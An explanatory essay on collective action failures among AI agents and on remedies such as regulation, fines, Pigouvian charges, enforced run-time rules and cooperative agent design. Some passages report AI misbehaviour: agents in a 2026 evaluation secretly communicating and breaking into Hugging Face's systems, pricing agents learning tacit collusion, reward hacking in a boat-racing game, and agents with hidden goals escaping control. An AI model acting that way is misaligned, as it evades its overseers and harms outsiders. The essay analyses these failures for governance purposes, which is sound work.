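# Government regulation as a way to coordinate AI agents and overcome collective action failures

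## How agents that serve their users well can fail together

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, by taking actions such as setting prices, booking tables or running other software. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Much research is about whether a single agent does what its principal wants. Having many agents and principals adds a difficulty, because the best action for each agent may depend on what the others do. Each agent can then serve its own principal as well as possible, yet every principal can end up worse off than if all the agents had held back. Social scientists call this a collective action failure. Overfishing and traffic congestion are familiar examples among people, and governments have often responded with quotas, charges and fines. People disagree about whether governments should do the same for AI agents,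 or whether better agents or private rules would solve the problem.

### Ten agents on one service

Suppose ten people each have an AI agent, and all ten agents use the same online database. Each agent can use the database sparingly, or it can use it heavily, sending far more queries in the hope of a slightly better answer. Before any slowdown, sparing use gives the agent's user 10 units of benefit, and heavy use gives 16.5. But each agent that uses the database heavily slows it down, which reduces the benefit to each of the ten users by 1 unit, including that agent's own user.

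If one agent switches from restraint to heavy use while the other nine don't change, its user gains 6.5 and loses 1, a net gain of 5.5. The net gain is the same however many of the other nine are already heavy users, because the congestion they cause affects this user either way. With *k* heavy users in all, a restrained agent earns 10 − *k* and a heavy one earns 16.5 − *k*.

| Heavy users | Each restrained user gets | Each heavy user gets | Total for all ten |
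|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 15.5 | 96.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 10.5 | 79 |
| 7 | 3 | 9.5 | 75.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 7.5 | 68.5 |
| 10 | – | 6.5 | 65 |

Heavy use is the better choice for each agent, so all ten choose it, and each user gets 6.5 instead of the 10 they would have had if all the agents had shown restraint. Each switch to heavy use gains the agent's own user 5.5 but takes 1 from each of the nine other users, so the group loses 3.5. Ten switches bring the total from 100 down to 65. Economists call the 9 units the other users lose an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision.

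Every agent here has done what its user wanted. None misread an instruction or pursued its own aim, so a user who checked his agent's records would find nothing to correct. If he told his agent to return to restraint while the other nine continued their heavy use, he would drop from 6.5 to 1. Heavy use by all ten is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is the only one, because the user of any agent still showing restraint could gain 5.5 by switching it to heavy use. Heavy use is also a dominant choice, meaning that it is best whatever the others do, so the agents would not benefit from predicting one another better.

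This is a ten-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. In the story that later made the game famous, two prisoners are held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to be the only defector, R is the reward when everyone cooperates, P is the punishment when everyone defects, and S is the "sucker" payoff for the only cooperator. For the ten database users, T is 15.5, R is 10, P is 6.5 and S is 1.

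Agents don't have to be selfish to fail together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the payoffs need not represent self-interest, and that a group whose members rationally pursue any goals may achieve less of them than if they had not pursued them rationally. Ten agents working for ten different charities would overload the database just as surely as selfish ones.

This result depends on the agents choosing once, without reacting to one another. If they meet repeatedly, with no known last round, each can hold back on the condition that the others do too. Suppose every agent holds back until somebody uses the database heavily, and then uses it heavily in every later round. Compared with continued restraint, an agent that breaks ranks gains its user 5.5 in one round and loses 3.5 in each round after that. Breaking ranks therefore brings no expected net gain if the chance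 of a further round is at least 5.5/9, or about 61 per cent. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, noted in comments on a draft of Flood's report on the 1950 experiment that a strategy of this kind is an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Such a strategy works only if the agents can observe what the others did, and even then restraint is not certain, because heavy use by everyone is also an equilibrium.

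### Direct and social alignment

In AI research, "alignment" means roughly that an AI system pursues the goals that people want it to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment that the word often conflates. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (their word for the principal), whether or not it imposes externalities on others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

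Direct alignment can fail when the principal works out what she wants, when she conveys it to the system, or when the system turns it into actions. Korinek and Balwit illustrate such a failure with Ted, who builds a program to screen job applications and wants it to be free of racial bias. He leaves race out of the training data, but the program picks up on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and its decisions are still biased. Their other character, Mark, builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation but leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what Mark wants and other people bear the harm. In a second version of the example, Mark had not foreseen the polarisation and is dismayed by it. The system and the harm are the same, but the failure is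 now one of direct alignment, because Mark gave his system too narrow a goal.

The ten agents on the database are like the untroubled Mark. Their direct alignment is already perfect, so further work on it would not help the group. At most, a more capable agent would find the extra 5.5 sooner.

In theory, a principal who cared about the other people would close the gap. Korinek and Balwit observe that direct and social alignment would coincide if those who set the goals of AI systems were perfect altruists, who gave everyone's welfare the same weight as their own. In the database example, less altruism would be enough. Heavy use gains the user 5.5, while the other nine users lose 9 in total, so a user who gave their losses more than about 61 per cent of the weight he gave his own would want his agent restrained. Most people care about strangers to some degree, but 61 per cent is a lot to expect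 for nine unknown users of a database. Korinek and Balwit treat the altruist as a benchmark rather than a plan, and they warn that an altruist who is wrong about what society wants, and whom no democratic process can correct, is in effect a dictator.

It is also hard to define what society wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method can combine the preferences of many individuals into a complete and rational ranking for the whole group, short of letting one member decide everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a more limited standard. They call an AI system socially aligned if its choices respect the rankings on which society generally agrees, and their definition doesn't cover cases where there is no agreement. In the database example, comparing 10 each with 6.5 each is easy because all ten users prefer 10. Comparing no heavy users with a single heavy user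 is harder, because nine people prefer the former but the tenth, who is getting 15.5, does not.

Some of the externalities that agents impose on other people don't need fixing. Two corporations with rival AI systems do each other a great deal of harm, since any improvement in one system takes customers from the other. Korinek and Balwit still count such systems as aligned with society, provided that they stay within the law and consumers benefit, because society has decided that it wants firms to compete.

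### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Overusing a database is only one way agents can fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts these failures by whether cooperation among the agents is desirable and by how far their objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective and still get in each other's way. Drivers, for example, are safe if everyone keeps left or if everyone keeps right, and each convention is a Nash equilibrium, but a mixture of the two is deadly. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model that is now long out of date. They trained one copy to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as drivers do in the US, and the other to pull over to the left, as drivers do in India. In 40 simulated encounters, the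 two failed to clear a path 31 times, while copies without this training failed twice. Drivers in this situation have no reason to cheat, so if one agent can announce what it is about to do, the others can go along with it. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate or where privacy or cost prevents it.

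Conflict arises from agents' incentives. Hammond and colleagues use the term broadly, for cases where agents' objectives differ without being wholly opposed and the agents end up at an outcome off the "Pareto frontier", meaning that some other outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Their everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if everybody's assistant does it, all the tables are reserved and the restaurants are half empty. Nobody needed a rule against this when it took an afternoon of phone calls. Hammond and colleagues note that many social arrangements work only because the number of people and what each can do are limited.

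The ten agents on the database are also a case of conflict, although on the strict definition the conflict begins only with the seventh heavy user. With up to six heavy users, each of them gets at least 10.5 and would be worse off if all the agents returned to restraint. With seven or more, everyone would be better off. The group's total falls from the first heavy user onwards, so the earlier rows of the table matter too. Greater capability may resolve miscoordination, but it does not resolve this conflict, because what each principal wants differs from what is good for all of them, and a more capable agent may just be better at getting what its own principal wants.

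Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of outsiders. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road use pricing agents that both keep the price high. Either could win customers by undercutting the other, but if both undercut, both earn less. This is again a prisoner's dilemma between the stations, but here the public wants them to defect, because drivers pay the higher price and have no say in it. Unlike the ten database users in the one-off version, the stations meet every day, so the reasoning about repeated play applies, and each keeps its price high for as long as the other does. Economists call this tacit collusion: competitors keep prices above the competitive level, or divide up a market, without any agreement or communication. Hammond and colleagues stress that agents may learn to do this simply because it is profitable, even though no developer intended it. Since about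 2020, researchers have looked for this behaviour in experiments with pricing agents.

Collusion also shows that whether agents are aligned depends on whose interests are counted. The two pricing agents are aligned with their principals, and even with the petrol sellers as a group, and are misaligned only with the larger society that includes the drivers.

Making agents more cooperative is therefore not always beneficial. An agent that communicates readily, reads others' intentions and responds to restraint with restraint will tend to do well on the road and on the database. The same abilities will help it collude to keep petrol prices high. Banning communication between agents would hinder some collusion but make miscoordination more likely.

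Hammond and colleagues conclude that even capable agents that are each aligned with their principals and have very similar objectives may together produce disastrous results. By "alignment" they mean what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment. Their conclusion does not show how often this will happen with actual agents, which may have habits of restraint that the arithmetic leaves out.

### What might be done about it

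*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) is a primer that applies lessons from the much older study of collective action to AI. It deals largely with the people and organisations that build AI, including the race among developers, more than with agents that act on somebody's behalf. Its three types of remedy still apply well enough to such agents, and it is easy to imagine government regulation, private markets or community self-organisation being used for the database.

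Under government regulation, a public authority caps the number of queries or imposes a charge or fine for heavy use. Korinek and Balwit favour bans on uses of AI that society finds too harmful to allow, and taxes on uses that are worthwhile but excessive. They also distinguish rules that bind the operator, who must then ensure that the system complies, from rules that bind the AI system directly. The older approach of binding only the operator is sufficient if operators obey the rules and systems obey their operators. Korinek and Balwit think that rules for the systems themselves become more important as either condition weakens.

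A market remedy would have the owner of the database charge for each query, so that heavy users pay for the slowdown they cause. This requires the service to be excludable, meaning that the owner can shut out those who do not pay. In his own summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) writes that individual and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is both excludable and non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use does not leave less for others. The database is rivalrous, since heavy use slows it down, but its owner can still exclude users, which nobody can do for a fishery on the high seas.

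Under self-organisation, the ten users would agree on a limit themselves, monitor one another, and exclude or retaliate against anyone who exceeded it. This might work for ten people who expect to share a database for years, but it seems less likely to work for a million strangers whose agents meet only once.

A fourth remedy is to change the agents themselves. A developer can train or instruct an AI agent to take into account the harm it does to others, whereas no government can rewrite a fisherman's aims. Shaping a single agent's aims in this way can be called objective design. If all ten agents on the database gave enough weight to the other users, the problem would disappear without a rule or a fee. If only one did, its user would be 5.5 worse off than with an ordinary agent and would have some reason to switch to one.

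An institution is a set of rules, with a way of enforcing them, that governs how multiple parties interact. A statute backed by an inspectorate is an institution, and so are the database owner's price list and the agreement among the ten users. Rules that firms, platforms, standards bodies or contracting parties make and enforce without the state are called private ordering, which includes much of what de Neufville and Baum classify as markets and self-organisation. Because institutions can be private, evidence that agents behave better under one does not by itself show that a government has to supply it.

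de Neufville and Baum conclude that no single type of remedy is likely to deal with the whole range of problems, and they suggest a mix. That is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open which remedy should do which part of the work. Drivers who all want to avoid a crash need a convention, and it hardly matters who announces it. The users of the database need something that changes what pays, or else agents that want something different. With the petrol stations, help has to come from outside the group, because the sellers and their agents are content with things as they are. The question is which of the four remedies works for which failure, and in particular where public regulation can do something that private rules and better agents cannot.

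## The case for public regulation

The people who shape an AI agent have little reason to care about anyone except its user. Neither the developer who trains and sells the agent nor the principal who instructs it gains anything by looking after the other nine users of the database. If a developer sold an agent that held back, each customer could gain 5.5 by switching to an ordinary agent, so the developer would lose customers until it dropped the feature. Competition may erode human supervision in the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), a summary of discussions at a retreat for researchers, predicts that reducing human oversight of agents will bring competitive advantages, which will undermine efforts to preserve that oversight.

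A rule that covers all ten users avoids this problem because it changes everyone's payoffs at once. If the penalty for heavy use exceeds the 5.5 a user gains from it, restraint is the better choice whatever the others do. Whoever enforces the rule has to count queries but doesn't have to know how the agents reach their decisions, so it doesn't matter whether an agent is a large language model or a simple script, or whether it cares about other people.

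So far this is an argument for common rules, which the owner of the database could write. The case for public regulation also requires a reason why the state should write them instead.

### Rules that apply while agents run

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, develop the argument for common rules into a detailed framework. They want safety to be guaranteed by rules enforced on agents at run time, rather than by developers' attempts to instil good dispositions during training.

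They distrust training for three reasons. It may leave an agent with goals its developer didn't intend. An agent may override a safety principle that stands in the way of its goal. Agents that behave well in isolation may drift into collusion when they interact repeatedly. Only the last of these resembles the problem on the database, where the agents have exactly the goals their users gave them.

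Pierucci and colleagues explain what training lacks using a scheme from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A full rule states who it applies to, what they must, may or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. A norm lacks the last part. "Agents must not use the database heavily at busy times" is a norm, and adding "or else the user pays 30" turns it into a rule. In this view, training and written instructions give an agent norms, which it will follow only while its dispositions or interests favour doing so.

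The framework supplies the "or else" with a governance graph, Pierucci and colleagues' term for a public chart of the standings an agent can have and the ways it can move between them. In one version, an agent that breaks the rules goes from active to warned, then to fined, then to suspended, and can return to active from any of these by behaving well. A public document, the manifest, lists the rules in machine-readable form. A monitoring program, the Oracle, compares the agents' recorded actions with the manifest, and another program, the Controller, imposes the penalties.

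If a small graph's only standings are active and suspended, a minor pricing anomaly brings the same penalty as a blatant cartel, and an aggressive agent may accept occasional suspensions and keep breaking the rules. Adding a warning stage makes the response more proportionate, but an agent could then overuse the database once, accept the warning, behave until it lapses, and start again without ever being penalized. Pierucci and colleagues list such "zero-cost cycles" among the weaknesses that future tests should look for.

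Pierucci and colleagues also claim that rules are easier to check than agents. To predict whether agents will behave well together, an inspector would have to examine at least every pair, which means 45 pairs for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. The graph of rules needs checking only once, and after that the monitoring work grows in proportion to the number of agents. This advantage is real but overstated. Checking the graph includes checking that each penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule, and that gain often depends on how many other agents there are and what they do. In the database example the gain happens to be 5.5 in every case, but in a cartel it would change whenever a competitor entered the market.

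### How large a penalty has to be

In Pierucci and colleagues' formula, an agent that breaks a rule gets its usual payoff minus a sanction, which must exceed the most that any agent can gain by breaking the rule. This assumes that every violation is penalized. A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), adds the probability that a violation is penalized.

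Let *G* be the gain from a violation, *p* the probability that it leads to a penalty, and *S* the size of the penalty. The violation then brings *G* − *pS* on average, so it doesn't pay if

*pS* ≥ *G*.

The left-hand side is the expected sanction. When the two sides are equal, breaking the rule and keeping it are equally good, so a cautious authority would set the expected sanction a little higher. For the database, *G* is 5.5, and the necessary fine rises quickly as detection gets worse.

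| Violations that lead to a fine | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| One in two | 11 |
| One in four | 22 |
| One in ten | 55 |
| One in a hundred | 550 |

If one violation in four is detected and the fine is 22, a heavy user has a three-in-four chance of keeping a gain of 5.5 and a one-in-four chance of ending up 16.5 worse off, so his expected gain is zero. A larger fine can make up for poorer detection, but raising it beyond what a user can pay deters him no further, and a user who gets 10 units from the database may be unable to pay 550.

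Mistakes and delays also raise the fine needed to deter violations. If 5 per cent of restrained users are fined in error, deterrence depends on how much more likely a violator is to be fined than a restrained user. If 25 per cent of violations are penalised, that difference is 20 percentage points, and the fine must exceed 5.5/0.20, or 27.5. The gain and the probability of a fine must also cover the same period. If nobody checks the records until an agent has used the database heavily for ten rounds, its user has gained 55, and with a 25 per cent chance of a penalty, the fine must exceed 220.

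A charge for heavy use follows a different principle, which is to make people pay for the harm they do to others. Such taxes are called Pigouvian after the economist Arthur Pigou, whose examples included factory smoke (*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each heavy user of the database takes 1 unit from each of nine other people, so the Pigouvian charge is 9. With ten identical users, this charge has the same effect as an expected fine of 6. Both exceed 5.5, so nobody uses the database heavily.

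A charge and a fine have different effects when some users gain more from heavy use than others. Suppose that one of the ten users is a hospital, which would gain 12 from heavy use, and another is a student, who would gain 7. With a charge of 9, the hospital pays and goes ahead, and the group is 3 better off in total. The student holds back, which is also the right outcome because the others would lose 9 if he went ahead. With an expected fine of 6, both go ahead, and the student's use leaves the group 2 worse off. A ban with a very large penalty would stop both, even though the hospital's use benefits the group overall. Pierucci and colleagues call their sanction a "Pigouvian correction", but they set it by what the offender gains, whereas Pigou's tax depends on what others lose. If the authority can measure the harm and some heavy use is worthwhile, a charge is better. The authority must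 still detect the use, and if it detects only one case in four, it has to collect 36 each time.

Pierucci and colleagues say that properly set rules work regardless of an agent's internal preferences. Their formula doesn't support so strong a claim, because it measures the agent's gain by the agent's own goals. If training has left an agent with a hidden goal, as they fear, nobody knows how large that gain is or whether a fine matters to the agent at all. Suspension is more robust, since an agent without access can't overuse the database whatever its goals. Fines work best on agents that faithfully serve a principal who dislikes paying them. The ten agents on the database are like this, so the deterrence argument is stronger for collective action failures than for agents that have escaped their principals' control.

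### What an objective leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that an AI system's objective is unavoidably incomplete, much as a contract is. A designer who writes a better objective may therefore still need outside rules. The parties to a contract can't think of everything that might happen, writing more terms takes effort, and some matters are impossible to prove to a court. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday may not mention hurricanes or rotten peas. Designers of AI systems face similar limits. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

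An AI agent's reward is especially likely to leave out consideration for other people, because it is difficult to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car. Designers can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. Strengthening the reward for speed may then make the car less considerate. They draw on a result in economics that also explains why a school might prefer to pay teachers a fixed salary, since paying by test scores would encourage teachers to prepare pupils for tests and neglect what the tests don't measure.

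Contracts between people work fairly well despite their gaps. Suppose a worker agrees to carry boxes across a room for a fixed sum per box, and a vase later appears in her path. She will walk around it, although the contract doesn't cover vases. A robot whose reward covers only the boxes will knock it over. The worker knows that she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. Courts and customs add terms that the contract left out, and both parties rely on this when they sign. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will also need to use norms from outside the objective.

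This argument supports outside institutions in general more than it supports the state, because many of the sanctions that protect the vase are private, such as a bad reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also think external penalties would be difficult to apply to AI, so they propose building systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count it as a loss, in the way that people internalise shame. Pierucci and colleagues instead rely on formal penalties alone, because AI may lack anything that works reliably like shame. This disagreement matters more for an agent that runs for months unsupervised than for one with an attentive principal, who pays the fine and can change the agent's instructions.

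Rules have gaps too. The Controller that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe can enforce only what the manifest declares. If the manifest limits the number of queries per agent, a user could run five agents, each just under the limit. A judge, unlike the Controller, could decide that this breaks the rule in substance. Such gaps are a reason to have a court or something like it behind any automatic system of rules, although private arbitrators can interpret rules as well.

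### Why the state should make the rules

The state can bind people who haven't agreed to its rules. Suppose nine of the ten users sign an agreement to hold back and the tenth refuses. Each of the nine gets 9, and the tenth gets 15.5. The nine can retaliate by using the database heavily too, but they would also hurt each other. The owner of the database could exclude the tenth user, but many shared resources have no owner who can do that. A voluntary agreement wouldn't help with the two petrol stations, because both sellers profit from the high price, but a law against the conduct applies to both without their consent.

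The state can also compel evidence. A competition authority can demand a firm's internal records and penalise it for withholding them, whereas a customer who suspects collusion usually sees only the price. Better evidence raises the probability of detection, *p*, and so lowers the fine needed. In the database example, raising detection from one violation in ten to one in two cuts the fine from 55 to 11. Private parties can write inspection rights into a contract, but these bind only the people who sign it. Legal powers don't guarantee good detection, since an AI agent's records may not show why it acted as it did.

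Finally, somebody has to decide whose interests count, such as whether the hospital's research is worth slowing down everyone else, or how much profit petrol sellers should make at drivers' expense. Arrow's theorem rules out a general formula for combining such preferences, so the answer depends on who has the authority to choose. An elected legislature has a better claim to this authority than a database company, because the people affected can vote it out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly objects to letting the companies that build AI agents own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs those agents, because the companies would have a conflict of interest.

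With these powers, a state could do things that a private body often couldn't, though governments might not use them competently, or at all.

### Who means the state by "institutions"

Several works from 2026 call for designing institutions for AI agents, but many of them don't mean government regulation. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) begins with an incident from July of that year. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation, found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Törnberg takes this as evidence that collective outcomes depend on the rules of interaction as well as on the individual agents. The incident differs from the database example because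 OpenAI had not authorised the agents to do any of this.

Törnberg derives seven principles from research on human institutions. Those who benefit from shared goods should contribute to them. Authority should be accountable and open to challenge. Different functions should be separate, judgements should be independent, and criticism should lead to correction. Humans should set the overall purposes and revise the rules as they learn from experience. He applies these principles to scientific research by AI agents. Agents can produce papers much faster than anyone can review them, which makes reviewing a collective action problem. He suggests that the operators of agents should earn credits for reviewing and spend them when they submit papers. He anticipates that some would write superficial reviews to collect credits, so he also suggests reviewing the reviews.

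Törnberg has not yet tested these proposals. He wants researchers to place matched populations of agents under different rules and compare the results, which is much easier with software than with human societies. He runs a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that follows five of the principles, so he has some stake in the idea. The rules he has in mind come from "legitimate human authority", which could be a journal's editors or a parliament. He acknowledges that experiments can show whether agents keep to the objectives people set for them, but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

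Other works use the word "institution" even more broadly. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies it to the internal structure of a multi-agent system, in which one agent checks another's work and each can see only certain information. *Governance by Design* (2026) specifies sixteen social institutions for agents across the internet, including bodies to allocate capital and maintain common standards. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 workshop presentation by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, describes the databases, code and computing power that agents share as "artificial commons". It argues for designing rules at the level of the group but leaves open who should make them. Pierucci and colleagues also leave this open. They expect regulators to inspect manifests, but either a marketplace or a ministry could write them.

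*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives the state a much clearer role. It describes how governments correct market failures through taxes, fines, licensing, approval before sale and disclosure laws. It points out that these tools depend on knowing who people are, and that AI agents have no identity system comparable to birth registrations and driving licences for humans. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering agents by extending existing digital identity laws. These two works support public regulation directly, while the others support the weaker claim that groups of agents need rules of some kind.

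### Which instrument suits which failure

Governments can change agents' payoffs in several ways, and each works better for some failures than for others.

| Instrument | Failure it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with a penalty | Conduct that is easy to define and nearly always harmful | Reserving every table in town and cancelling all but one |
| Charge | Overuse of something that is worthwhile in moderation | A fee for heavy use of the database |
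| Liability | Serious harm to identifiable people that lawmakers didn't foresee | Compensation for workers injured by a faulty part that an agent ordered |
| Compulsory shared infrastructure | Miscoordination, or harm that nobody can trace | A common protocol for emergency vehicles, or a register of agents |
| Change to market structure | Tacit collusion without any forbidden act | Preventing two neighbouring petrol stations from merging |

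Unlike bans and charges, liability doesn't require lawmakers to identify the harmful activity in advance, because a court can look at the harm after it has happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an order placed by an agent can affect a seller, a rival firm, and workers who use an unsafe product, none of whom agreed to let the agent act. Making somebody pay for that harm requires attribution, meaning that a court can trace it to an agent and to the person or firm behind it. Even with perfect records, liability would do little about heavy use of the database, because each user loses only 1 unit to each heavy user and has no good reason to sue. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) recommends liability, along with audits and disclosure, for a different problem, a failure of direct alignment in which a purchasing agent's learned objective differs from what its principal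 wants.

Shared infrastructure can solve miscoordination on its own, and it makes the other instruments more effective. In the database example, a register of agents would change nothing without a fine or charge, but it would help the authority identify whom to charge. The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks that regulators cannot build such infrastructure alone and that private companies will have to do much of the work. Taxes can also help, even when they don't put a price on any particular harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that the revenue can pay for a stronger regulator, which would mean a higher *p* in the database example.

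Collusion is the most difficult case for penalties. If two pricing agents keep prices high without communicating, it may be hard to say which act the law should forbid. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues draw on a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues (2026) of measures against collusion among people. These measures include leniency for members who report a cartel, which raises the chance of detection, and changes to the market itself, such as adding competing sellers, which usually makes it harder to keep prices high. Penalties may still be useful where a pattern of collusion is visible. In a simulated market, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found less collusion under enforced rules than under written instructions alone.

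### Could the state simply require cooperative agents?

Regulating agents and redesigning them partly overlap, because a government could regulate their design. A statute could require every agent on the database to weigh other users' losses at least 62 per cent as heavily as its own user's gains. All ten agents would then hold back. No developer would lose customers to a rival with a less considerate agent, unless that rival broke the law.

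Such a statute would still need enforcement. A user could gain 5.5 by altering his agent or replacing it with an illegal one, so the expected sanction must be at least 5.5, as it must be for heavy use. An authority can count queries more easily than it can measure how much weight an agent gives to other people. But testing the products of a few large developers before sale may be easier than watching millions of users afterwards. Regulating design therefore makes most sense where a few firms supply the agents and the agents' behaviour in use is hard to observe.

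The main advocates of outside rules also want to change the agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal depends on technical work to build AI systems that can read a community's norms. Pierucci and colleagues propose to let agents interact under enforced rules and then train new agents on the law-abiding behaviour that results. They have not yet shown that this works. They object to other kinds of training because an agent may abandon what it has learned when its goal requires it, and the same objection applies to their proposal.

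A legal duty to cooperate would also have to specify whom agents must cooperate with. Two pricing agents that gave full weight to each other's profits would keep petrol expensive, so the law would have to require them to consider drivers' interests instead, or to ignore each other's interests and compete. For agents using the database, it would have to require consideration for the other users. The right objective varies by market, and somebody has to choose it, revise it when conditions change, and decide the cases it doesn't cover.

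## The case for building cooperation into the agents

Public rules change the consequences of an agent's choices for its user. Another approach is to build agents that cooperate even when no rule requires it, which is the aim of a field called Cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's programme. It noted that most AI research had tried to make individual systems more intelligent, and called for work on the ability of groups to cooperate as well.

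Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation draws on understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Suppose a car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may make room, but only if the car will move on and not stay in his lane. The car and the driver have to understand and communicate their intentions, but the driver also needs a commitment he can rely on. In the prisoner's dilemma, Dafoe and colleagues point out, better understanding and communication would not help, because the players already know everything relevant. They would not help the ten agents on the database either, for the same reason.

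The programme's list includes institutions, so it doesn't claim that good agents make rules unnecessary. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise wants developers to train agents to cooperate, as well as action in the wider ecosystem where those agents operate.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that greater capability won't produce cooperation by itself. Developers mostly train AI systems on fixed data and score them on fixed tests, but once a system is in use, people, firms and other AI systems react to what it does. In their version of the restaurant example, rival booking agents learn to make phantom reservations, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour, and the pattern disappears.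 Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test agents against counterparts that adapt to them, but say no existing test meets all their requirements.

They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This definition fits the repeated version of the database example, but the one-off version has only one equilibrium. There, designers would have to change what the agents want or give them a way to make binding commitments.

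### Giving weight to other people

The simplest change is to make each agent count other people's gains and losses. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to every other user's payoff, where its own user's payoff has a weight of 1. As with an altruistic user, restraint becomes the better choice once *w* exceeds 5.5/9, or about 0.61. The agent behaves as if it faced a charge of 9*w* for heavy use. At a weight of 1, this equals the Pigouvian charge of 9, so the hospital's agent goes ahead and the student's holds back. At a weight of 0.62, the implied charge is only about 5.6, less than the 7 the student would gain, so his agent also goes ahead.

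The weight needed also depends on how many people are affected. If a hundred people shared the database and each heavy user still took 1 unit from each of the others, a weight of 5.5/99, or about 0.06, would be enough. A small weight is enough because the losses add up across many people, but the agent has to know how many people are affected and how much each of them loses. A public authority needs the same information to set a charge, but it can gather it once for everybody.

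An agent that cares about everyone may also serve its own user badly. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) notes that an agent with access to somebody's bank account shouldn't give money away without permission, and that one negotiating a contract shouldn't split the difference if it could get a better deal. The paper concludes that cooperation between self-interested parties has to come from incentives that benefit both. An agent could in principle bargain hard with a supplier and still spare bystanders, but its developer would have to tell it whom to bargain hard with and whom to spare.

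### Commitments that depend on the other side

An agent can stay loyal to its user and still hold back on the condition that other agents do too. Dafoe and colleagues point out that one such commitment is enough to solve the prisoner's dilemma, because if one player is bound to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates, the other player's best choice is to cooperate. In a one-off game, however, people normally have to choose before they can see the others' choices.

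*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how software can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that chooses for him after reading the other player's program. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. A player who submits a different program faces defection, so he gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Neither player can gain by changing only his own program, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

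All ten database users could submit the same program, which holds back if all ten programs are identical and otherwise uses the database heavily. Each user then gets 10. If one user submits a different program, the other nine programs use the database heavily, and that user gets at most 6.5. Because the programs can read one another, this works in a single round, whereas the repeated game relied on the threat of heavy use in later rounds.

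Tennenholtz also proved that, with any number of players, conditional programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could secure if all the others combined against him. For a database user, that minimum is 6.5. Full restraint meets this condition, but so do some unfair arrangements. In one, three named users are heavy users and get 13.5 each, while the other seven hold back and get 7 each. If one of the seven stopped holding back, the others' programs would push him down to 6.5.

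Matching texts is also fragile, since two developers are unlikely to write exactly the same program. Later researchers designed programs that look for evidence of cooperation instead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's.

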